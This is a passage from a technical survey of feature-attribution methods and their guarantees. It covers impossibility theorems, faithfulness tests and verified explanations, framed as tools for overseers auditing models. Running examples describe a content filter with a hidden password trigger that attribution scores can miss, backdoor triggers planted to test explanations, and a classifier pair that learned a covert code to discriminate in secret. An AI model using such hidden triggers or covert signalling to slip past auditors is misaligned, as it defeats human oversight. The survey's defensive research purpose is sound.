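Here $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use one of Merlin's features. For small tables, Morgana can try every selection of features. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 columns out of 14. For images, Morgana has to rely on a search that may miss some selections.

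The other number, $\kappa$, measures a kind of correlation in the data that can make precision low even when Arthur makes few mistakes. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of all the fruits. The second has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of all the fish. If Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur misclassifies only two pictures. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is only 50%. In this example $\kappa$ is 6.

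The guaranteed precision falls as $\kappa$ grows. If both error rates are 5% and $\alpha$ is 1, it is 90% for $\kappa=1$, 71% for $\kappa=6$ and 44% for $\kappa=20$, which is worse than a coin toss. Nobody knows how to calculate $\kappa$ for realistic data, and in theory it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues assume $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are moderate, and suspect Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a large $\kappa$.

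The experiments support the assumption on a small scale. For two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, the bound stayed below the measured precision. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but loose when Merlin could show only a few.

Another experiment tested whether a classifier could discriminate in secret. The researchers trained one on census data to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without protection against Morgana, Merlin and Arthur developed a code in which showing "education" meant a man and showing "working hours" meant a woman. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The researchers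 had first removed the marital status and relationship columns from the data, which correlate with sex and which Merlin could otherwise use to convey it.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use such a system to check hiring decisions by supplying its own Morgana, which would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin. The auditor would also need suitable test cases, because Morgana can only select features that an input contains, and both error rates are averages over the test data. If the test messages for a content filter never include the password, Morgana can't send it, and the error rates don't measure how Arthur would respond to it.

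## Impossibility results for feature attribution

With enough model runs, a user can estimate Shapley values as closely as they like. Several theorems show that problems remain even when an attribution is exact. These theorems rest on different assumptions and do not cover some certificates.

### Same scores, different behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. One is completeness, which for a baseline distribution $\mu$ requires the scores to add up as follows:

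$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models. Any method with both properties gives feature $j$ in such a sum the score $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. This score compares the output at $x$ with an average over inputs that may be far from $x$, so it need not reflect what happens when the feature changes slightly.

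A one-dimensional example shows the problem. The input lies between −1 and 1, the baseline is uniform over that range, and we explain the output at $x = 0$. The model $f(x) = x$ rises at 0, and the model $f(x) = -x$ falls there. Both output 0 at that point and average 0 over the baseline, so both score 0, as does a model that ignores its input. If $f(x) = x$ holds only up to 0.2 and the output then falls with a slope of −5.25, the average drops to −1 and the score at 0 becomes 1, although the model is unchanged near 0. The mirror image of this model about $x = 0$ falls at 0 and also scores 1.

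The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any target score, it picks a slope further away that produces that score. The proof requires a class of models, such as ReLU networks, that is rich enough to contain these functions, and a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood.

An auditor who has only the scores must give the same verdict on both models. A rule that correctly flags the falling model 90% of the time also wrongly flags the rising one 90% of the time. So across all the models in the class, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

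The content filter has a similar problem, although the theorem does not cover its inputs, which record only whether each word is present. With an empty baseline, a second filter without a password would have the same Shapley values as the original on message A, which contains words 1 to 3. But if word 8 were added, only the original filter would let the message through.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution scores may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method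 clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less surprising because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely has much effect.

Shapley values divide the difference from the baseline among the features. One can also object, correctly, that this is a different task from predicting the effects of changes, but people use the values to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

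Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and querying the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and the output never changes faster than the input. Five evenly spaced queries would reveal any such change. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detecting a similar effect.

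### Useful advice has to jump

People who receive a model's decision often want to know how to change it. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider someone who can move their input by a limited distance and wants a sufficiently better output. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within that distance would work, its vector of scores points in the direction of one such change. They prove that for some continuous models, every recourse-sensitive attribution is discontinuous, so its scores must jump between some almost identical inputs.

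The model $f(x) = x^2$ is one example. Suppose a person can change $x$ by up to 1 and needs the output to rise by at least 0.5. Only increasing $x$ works above $x = 0.25$, so the attribution must be positive there, and only decreasing $x$ works below $x = -0.25$, so it must be negative there. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between these points, where it gives no direction even though both directions work. SmoothGrad's attribution here is $2x$, which is continuous and fails at $x = 0$.

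The failures aren't always confined to single points. For a model with one peak at 0, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives negative scores on both sides of the peak. Someone far to the right who wants a lower output would follow the score back towards the peak, which raises the output. This is a harsh test, because Integrated Gradients measures contributions, not directions of change.

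Fokkema and colleagues also tested attribution methods on an image checker that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between person and background. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat attribution maps, although darkening the background would have made the checker accept it.

The conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every rejected input then has a single nearest acceptable point, which moves smoothly as the input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex models do. A more practical option is to list every direction that works. Near 0 in the example, the list would contain both left and right, so the explanation would not have to switch suddenly between them.

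Certified attribution maps don't contradict the theorem, because they don't show which way to change an input and they can abstain. But the theorem is a reason not to demand stable explanations everywhere, since a smooth explanation can hide a point where the right advice changes abruptly. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first if the purpose is to help people change a decision.

### Credit for irrelevant features

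Exact Shapley values can also conflict with exact proofs of sufficiency. Researchers in formal logic call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone fixes the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

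The Shapley values here use the average output over all inputs that match the known features. That average is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 is irrelevant, but it raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

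Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. For 62% of the functions, at least one input has an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one, and for 12%, a relevant feature scores zero on some input. These problems occur in about 10% and 4% of all combinations of function and input, respectively. Most of these functions probably look nothing like trained models, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, show the same problems in classifiers with several classes, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model in which the deciding feature scores zero.

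The best defence of Shapley values is that they measure a feature's effect on the expected output, which is different from its relevance. Someone who knows only that feature 2 is 1 is right to expect a higher output. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature, so the scores mislead anyone who wants to know what could change the prediction. Relevance is the better standard for an overseer who wants to know that.

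*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the problem is the payoff, not the Shapley formula. It proposes a payoff of 1 for any set of features that is sufficient for the prediction and 0 for any other set. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

With this change, the password (word 8) gets the highest score in the content filter example on message A, an ordinary message that doesn't contain it. A set is sufficient over the whole domain if it contains at least two of words 1 to 3 and the absence of word 8. In a random order, word 8 comes after at least two of those three words half the time, so it scores 1/2, while words 1 to 3 score 1/6 each.

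However, computing each payoff requires a proof of sufficiency, which is feasible only for small or simple models. For complex models, the program nuSHAP instead checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs. If the sample varies the other words but never includes the password, word 8 again scores 0 and words 1 to 3 again score 1/3 each.

### Explanations that rule nothing out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an explanation adds to a prediction. A person starts with a class of models that might include the real one. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The researchers then draw a finite set of test points at random and call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on those points that the prediction allowed. This is a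 very weak requirement, but many explanations fail it when the class contains arbitrarily complex models.

Gradients fail because a tiny wiggle around the explained input can give any candidate model any gradient there. The wiggle doesn't affect the model's output at the test points, which almost certainly lie outside the wiggle. If the gradient can change only at a limited rate, the wiggle must cover a wider region, and the gradient becomes informative.

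The impossibility argument for SHAP relies on continuous features. SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. Random test points almost never share a value with that input. A sufficiently deep decision tree can therefore produce any outputs at the test points and still have the required SHAP scores.

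The table also includes anchors, which are rules such as "income above a certain level", and counterfactuals, which are inputs that get a different label. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as the input being explained.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
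| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

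Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a complex model can satisfy any finite number of them with small local changes. The results also hold when the person supplying the explanations is honest. A later section covers suppliers who may be dishonest.

The definition's main weakness is that it counts only what an explanation excludes with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't exclude any pattern of labels on 100 test points, even though it makes it extremely unlikely that 100 random points satisfying the rule would all get a label other than the anchor's. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition for future work. That version might take account of what imprecise anchors make unlikely, but a gradient comes with no comparable percentage. The theorems cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models for later.

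### Equally good models that disagree

An attribution that is accurate for one model may be wrong for the next version. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by overall importance when a company retrains a model with a different random seed. They want a ranking to be faithful (it matches each model's own order of importance), stable (retraining doesn't change it) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order). Completeness here does not refer to the sum of the scores.

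Suppose words 1 and 2 almost always occur together in the training data. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate filters, one relying mostly on word 1 and the other mostly on word 2. A complete ranking has to put one of the words first, say word 1. A stable ranking keeps that order for both filters, so it is unfaithful to the filter that relies on word 2. The proof requires only that two such models exist, a condition called the Rashomon property.

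Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, while their numerical results for particular kinds of model need further axioms about training. The Lean check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but only experiments can show whether real training fits those assumptions. They also found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

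Their remedy, DASH, averages SHAP scores over many retrained models. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of two features flips less than 1% of the time. Features that are interchangeable in the data end up tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. The average also doesn't describe any single model. If only one of 25 filters had a password, averaging would divide the password's score by 25.

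An overseer who judges one deployed model doesn't need stability across retraining, and the theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of that model's features. Stability matters when a conclusion has to hold after the model is retrained. For example, a lender's audit could find that income matters more than the debt-to-income ratio, and the next training run could reverse the order.

### Guarantees that escape

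Whether a certificate avoids these problems depends largely on what two models must share if both receive it for the same input and prediction.

| Certificate | What the two models must share | Escapes? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable attribution map | The certified part of the map | No |
| Shapley values within a stated error | Similar scores | No |
| Proof that selected features are sufficient | The same prediction on every covered input | Yes |
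| Proof that added features don't change the prediction | The same prediction on every covered masked input | Yes |
| Stability rate, or sufficiency for most completions | The same prediction on most covered inputs, if the rate is high | Partly |

The impossibility results still apply to attributions with stability guarantees or error bounds, because these guarantees concern the attribution, and models that behave differently can share an attribution. More samples or a larger radius can't change that. Günther and colleagues show one exception. A gradient becomes informative if it stays nearly the same around the input, because the model must then be nearly linear there. Certificates for smoothed maps don't establish that the gradient is this stable, since they cover a majority or an average over noisy copies of the input.

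The impossibility results don't apply to proofs of sufficiency and stability, because these proofs concern the model's outputs on a specified set of inputs. They don't divide the output into scores, so the theorem on complete and linear methods doesn't cover them. Each proof also covers only one model, so the company needs new ones after retraining. Sampled versions are only partly exempt, because the rare inputs that change the prediction could be the ones that matter.

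This way around the impossibility results works only within the perturbation set. On message A, the filter with a password and the filter without one can get the same certificates unless that set includes messages with word 8 added.

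## Faithfulness tests of heuristic and certified attributions

Researchers test whether an attribution is faithful by changing the model, the input or the training data and checking whether the results fit the attribution. The tests often disagree, and an unfaithful attribution can pass some of them. Most of the evidence concerns heuristic methods, but the same tests help show how much faithfulness each certificate guarantees.

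### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced two "sanity checks" in 2018. In one, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and computes the attribution map again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that barely changes can't have depended on it. In the other, the tester trains a network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), many gradient-based methods failed because their maps were insensitive to both kinds of randomisation.

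Passing these checks proves little. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because new weights would produce a new pattern. The checks also compare a working network with a useless one, while an overseer may need to tell two working models apart. Even exact Shapley values can fail to distinguish working models, as they did for the content filter and the filter without a password.

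### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test masks features in order of importance, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the features in the same order. Two related scores need only a set $R$ of selected features. If $s$ is the model's score for the class it originally predicted, $x_R$ the input with only $R$ visible and $x_{\setminus R}$ the input with $R$ removed, then

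$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the selected features are enough to preserve the model's score, and high comprehensiveness, because the model needs them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

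For example, suppose a spam filter gives a score of 1 to a message with the words "lottery", "bank" and "details". The score is 0.5 for "lottery" alone and 0.9 for the message without it. The score is 0.1 for "bank" alone and 0.5 for the message without it. As a one-word explanation, "lottery" has the better sufficiency (a drop of 0.5 against 0.9), but "bank" has the better comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.5 against 0.1). Both results are correct, because "lottery" is stronger evidence by itself and removing "bank" lowers the score more.

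A third measure, infidelity, tests the numerical scores instead of a selected set. The tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the actual fall in the output with the fall that the attribution $\phi$ predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\right].$$

Infidelity can also contradict each of the other two scores. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which changes to test and how to combine the results, and that testers should justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the main reasons for the refusal. The legal setting supports some choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons but leaves others open.

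Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures how the prediction changes when it sets features to zero, should in theory get the best possible result on such tests. The 2025 survey describes a deliberately wrong attribution, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

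An attribution can get perfect scores on both tests and still miss a trigger. For message A, which contains words 1 to 3, the set of words 1 and 2 gets the best possible score on both tests, because the filter still blocks the message when only those two words are visible and allows it when they are removed. Neither test adds word 8, the password, so the scores don't reflect its effect.

### Damage from the mask

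Masking is supposed to remove information, but a scan with black squares may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The resulting distortion is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would count those irrelevant parts as important. LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they compute their scores from masked inputs.

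In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the choice of mask can matter. They ran deletion tests on a classifier of breast MRI scans and measured the area under the confidence curve, which is lower when confidence falls faster.

| Order of deletion | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
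| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best attribution method was barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The patches' value was far outside the range of the real scans, and they apparently did so much damage that their position hardly mattered. Attention masking instead makes the network skip a patch, so nothing has to replace it. With masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order.

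The comparison also depended on whether the maps were class-specific. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, the result with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Comparing class-specific maps with general attention maps can therefore make the attention maps look less faithful than they are.

Another test is to retrain the model after removing the highest-scoring features from all the data, so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy barely falls, the removed features seem to have been unimportant. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in the original version of this test. But the test evaluates a new model. If words 1 and 2 always occur together, a retrained filter can use word 2 instead of word 1 without losing accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on word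 1.

### Calibrating missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by how much masking shifts the share of inputs in each class. If $p_c$ is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a classifier finds tumours in 50% of the original scans but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19.

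Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the classifier's prediction for the unmasked input as closely as possible. For brain scans with four classes, they fit only 20 numbers. The problem is convex, so standard optimisation finds the best solution, and the fits they timed took five seconds or less. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of masked features, because the bias varies with the amount of masking.

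Tests of MCal used eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. Retraining the models on masked inputs left a bias of about 0.006 on each of the tabular datasets, while MCal reduced it to 0.00002 on one of them. On the brain scans, retraining did best, with a bias of 0.0007. MCal's advantage over retraining seems to come from using a separate correction for each amount of masking, since a single correction usually did worse. Built-in support for missing features did not solve the problem, and it increased the bias on two tabular datasets.

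The measure also counts correct shifts between classes as bias. The content filter blocks a message only if it contains at least two of words 1 to 3. Suppose half of all messages contain all three words and the rest contain none of them. The filter blocks 50% of the original messages, but only 25% when a mask hides each word with probability one half. The measured bias is then 0.13, although the filter handles missing words correctly. Conversely, a model that assigned random labels to masked inputs, in the same proportions as for the original inputs, would have no measured bias.

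LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency scores on the corrected brain-scan classifier than on the original. This is weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful, because the correction keeps predictions from changing when features are masked, which would probably improve the scores even for randomly selected features. The explanations also describe the corrected classifier, so they may not apply if a hospital uses the original. Sridhar and colleagues found that the corrected version was about as accurate, so a hospital could use it instead.

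*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a given set of interventions. An attribution must predict their effects, and training must have prepared the model for them.

### Planting a feature with a known influence

A tester who knows which features a model uses can check an attribution against them. FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images, comes close to providing that knowledge. Each of its 50 kinds of bird has a particular combination of beak, wings and other parts. The tester measures a part's true importance by removing it and recording how much the network's score falls. This test is fair because the training images also include birds with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the design to silhouettes, time series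 and tables. They tested nine common attribution methods and found significant limitations.

This "truth" still depends on a definition. Removing any one word from message A leaves the filter's decision unchanged, so every word has a true importance of zero, and Shapley values of 1/3 for words 1 to 3 would count as errors. In the tabular version, a feature's importance is the effect of lowering it by one step out of 100. SHAP with a baseline of zero measures the effect of a much larger change, so its scores can differ from the planted truth without being wrong.

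*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct attribution. This assumes that the network ignores the backgrounds, which is reasonable because they don't help to identify the shape, but could be wrong.

Backdoors give the tester more control. The tester trains a network to change its prediction whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a yellow square, and checks whether the attribution highlights the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven methods this way, and only one could identify entire triggers with high confidence. But a network may respond to part of a trigger or to similar patterns, so an attribution that highlights only half of the square could be accurate. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* calls the existing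 backdoor tests unreliable and proposes triggers that generalise less. Later work on backdoor benchmarks also addresses other influences on the results, such as how testers process the scores and which model outputs they explain.

Success at highlighting a planted feature can also be misleading. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, so it was useless. In the last, the training images had no watermarks. The networks trained with the useful watermark performed much worse when it stopped being a clue, which shows they relied on it.

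All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever setting the network was trained in. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

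When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that zero meant white instead of black, two of the methods gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed about as well as before, so the methods probably reacted to the pixel values themselves.

An overseer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted watermark that a network learned a shortcut. The experiment is less conclusive about faithfulness. A network may process a useless watermark to cancel its effect on the animal behind it, and an attribution that highlights the watermark could then be accurate.

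### What each certificate implies

| Certificate | Relation to faithfulness | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of sufficiency over the whole domain | Implies part of it | The label survives any change to the other features, including masking |
| Proof of sufficiency in a small ball | Implies a small part | The label survives small changes, but perhaps not masking |
| Full stability of the original model | Implies part of it | The label survives any masking of the other features |
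| High stability rate of the original model | Implies part of it, on average | The label survives most of the sampled additions |
| Stability of a smoothed model | Implies part of it for that model only | Nothing about the original model |
| Shapley values within a stated error | Can imply part of it | The scores are close to the exact ones for the chosen baseline |
| Stable attribution map | Independent | Nothing about the model's use of the features |

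A proof of sufficiency over the whole domain is a stronger claim about the model's behaviour than a good result on the sufficiency test. But it guarantees only that the label stays the same. The model's confidence could still fall from 99% to 51% when the other features are removed, so a heuristic explanation could get a better sufficiency score.

The proof does not guarantee comprehensiveness. If a photograph shows two goldfish, one fish may be enough for the label, but removing it leaves the other, so the label may not change. A minimal explanation comes a little closer to guaranteeing comprehensiveness, because for every selected feature, changing it and perhaps some unselected ones gives a covered input with a different prediction.

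Stability certificates also describe behavior on masked inputs, so missingness bias affects what they mean. If a classifier labels every heavily masked scan "healthy", almost any selection of patches from a healthy scan could be stable, even if the classifier makes little use of those patches in complete scans. The certificate would be correct but would mostly reflect how the classifier responds to masking.

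Certificates from smoothing and from the Merlin-Arthur method support such claims only about the classifiers those methods create. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their model on masked inputs, which should reduce missingness bias but moves the certified model further from the original.

Exact Shapley values solve a weighted regression, so they have the lowest infidelity, for masks drawn with the regression's weights, of all attributions whose scores add up to the total change in output. Musco and Witter's guarantee keeps the error of the fit close to this minimum, but the minimum can still be large. On message A, the exact scores are off by 1/3 whenever one or two of words 1 to 3 remain. Error bounds for Shapley values also keep the sum of the scores close to the total change, but, as Sarpong and Commey note, methods built to satisfy completeness pass that test trivially.

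A certificate that a map is stable implies none of these properties, since even a constant map can get one. Deletion tests don't reliably expose such maps, as the nearly constant final-layer maps that Anani and colleagues certified did well on them. Randomising the weights would probably expose them better, since their grid pattern comes largely from the network's architecture.

These experiments don't settle whether certified attributions are more faithful than heuristic ones. Clark, Miró-Nicolau, Poolpol and their colleagues tested only heuristic methods. In their main deletion results, Anani and colleagues compare certified maps with one another, not with uncertified maps from the same methods. Bassan and colleagues did compare verified explanations with Anchors and SIS, but they judged them all by the property that their own method guarantees. FunnyBirds would allow a fairer test. Its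 birds have six parts, which can be kept or removed in only 64 ways, so a tester could run the network on every version of a bird and check both kinds of explanation against the same complete results.

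## Guarantees for language models and internal components

A classifier assigns one label to each input, but a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An attribution for generated text therefore has to specify which part of the answer it explains. It also has to specify the features, which can be prompt tokens, whole documents or earlier steps of the answer.

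*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Le chien est noir", French for "The dog is black". When Integrated Gradients is used to explain the word "noir", it gives most of the credit to "Le chien est", which the model wrote itself. This correctly explains the last step, but explaining how the prompt led to the sentence requires scores for the prompt alone. The paper calls confusing these two explanations the self-attribution fallacy. An overseer who makes this mistake when investigating a dangerous answer could learn only that the end of the answer followed from its beginning.

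### The gap in scale

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that competing verifiers had to analyse. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A benchmark devoted to transformers, the architecture behind language models, used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which were right about 60% of the time. The competition's sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters and read 30 numbers. A language model with 7 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than that sentence classifier.

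Transformers are hard to verify because of their structure as well as their size. Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together, and normalisation layers divide by such quantities, so the network isn't linear even after the verifier fixes which units are active. Each explanation also takes many proofs, which is partly why the largest network with verified explanations has only 17 million parameters.

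Sampling works on larger models. Researchers have used it to certify results for RoBERTa (the stability certificates described earlier), BERT and GPT-2 Small, whose standard versions have roughly 110 to 125 million parameters. But each certificate covers a label or the choice of the next word, not a whole answer.

### Verified explanations for short texts

The first verified explanations for text covered small classifiers that judge whether a film review or a tweet is positive. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) explained simple fully connected and convolutional networks that read up to 100 words. These networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For every word outside the explanation, the verifier considers all vectors in the smallest box that contains the word's *k* nearest neighbours. The explanation is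 the smallest set of words that guarantees the same prediction wherever the other words' vectors lie in their boxes.

La Malfa and colleagues used the same test on explanations from Anchors. On average, these preserved the prediction in at least 97% of random replacements, but at most 12.5% of the explanations passed the verifier, depending on the network and dataset. Failing the verifier doesn't prove that a real rewording would change the prediction, because most points in a box don't correspond to any word.

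The method can also check for a suspected bias. The user excludes certain words, such as people's names, from the explanation. If no sufficient explanation exists without them, changing only those words can flip the prediction. The classifier's prediction for one review depended on names such as Salma Hayek in this way.

The proof would probably not cover a secret trigger. The researchers trained the word vectors on the sentiment task itself, which places words with similar effects on the prediction close together. A word that reverses the prediction is therefore likely to be far from the words it could replace and outside their boxes.

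### Votes on random selections of words

EnsembleSHAP, the method of Wang and Jia, explains a classifier that works by voting. The classifier draws many random selections of *k* words from a message of *d* words, runs a model on each selection with the other words masked, and returns the most common label. Security researchers use such classifiers because an attacker who changes a few words can affect only the selections that include them. EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes, so it needs no further model runs. The score of word *i* is

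$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr(\text{selection votes for the winning label} \mid \text{selection includes word } i).$$

Wang and Jia prove that the scores add up to the winning label's share of the votes and rank the words in the same order as the voting classifier's Shapley values.

They also prove a limit on how well an attacker can hide. Suppose a message contains words 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless word 4, and the content filter votes on every selection of three words. Each of the four selections contains at least two of words 1 to 3, so the filter votes to block on all four. An attacker then replaces word 4 with the password, word 8. The filter now votes to allow on the three selections that include the password, so the message gets through. The password scores 1/4, and words 1 to 3 score 1/6 each.

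Any replacement for word 4 that makes the attack succeed must have the highest score. The attacker needs three of the four votes, so every selection containing the new word has to change its vote, and each of the other words appears in only two of those selections. The general theorem covers an attacker who changes up to *T* words, and gives a lower bound on how many of the changed words are among the *e* highest-scoring words.

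This guarantee, unlike certificates based on masking a single message, covers words that the original message doesn't contain, and the overseer doesn't need to know the password. But it applies only when someone uses the password successfully, so an overseer can't use it to find a password from ordinary messages. The guaranteed minimum also depends on the votes for the original message, so someone who receives only the altered version can read the scores but can't calculate the minimum.

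The theorem appears to fail with three or more labels, because it assumes that the new winner must gain votes. Suppose a message has 100 words, each selection contains 20, and the votes are split 50%, 42% and 8%. A changed word appears in 20% of the selections. The attacker can use half of these to move 10% of the votes from the first label to the third, making the split 40%, 42% and 18%. The second label wins without gaining a vote, so the changed word's score for that label need not rise. If all words started with equal scores, the formula would still guarantee that the changed word ranks first.

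Wang and Jia calculated certificates for a BERT classifier on three datasets. Two have only two labels, so this problem affects only the third, which contains news articles on four topics. The certificates had 99% confidence and used 10,000 selections, each keeping 20% of the words. The share of changed words that the explanation was guaranteed to include rose when the explanation could include more words and fell when the attacker could change more.

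The researchers also measured how well EnsembleSHAP finds actual attacks. When they planted trigger words in film reviews, its five highest-scoring words included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP, because the researchers calculated Shapley values for the underlying model instead of the voting classifier. Using the voting classifier would have taken far more computation.

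Wang and Jia report only measurements for the language model Vicuna-7B. They tested whether the scores could locate the harmful request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. For one type of jailbreak, 66% of the ten highest-scoring words belonged to the request, compared with 65% for LIME. For another, the figures were 43% and 34%.

### Scores for generated text

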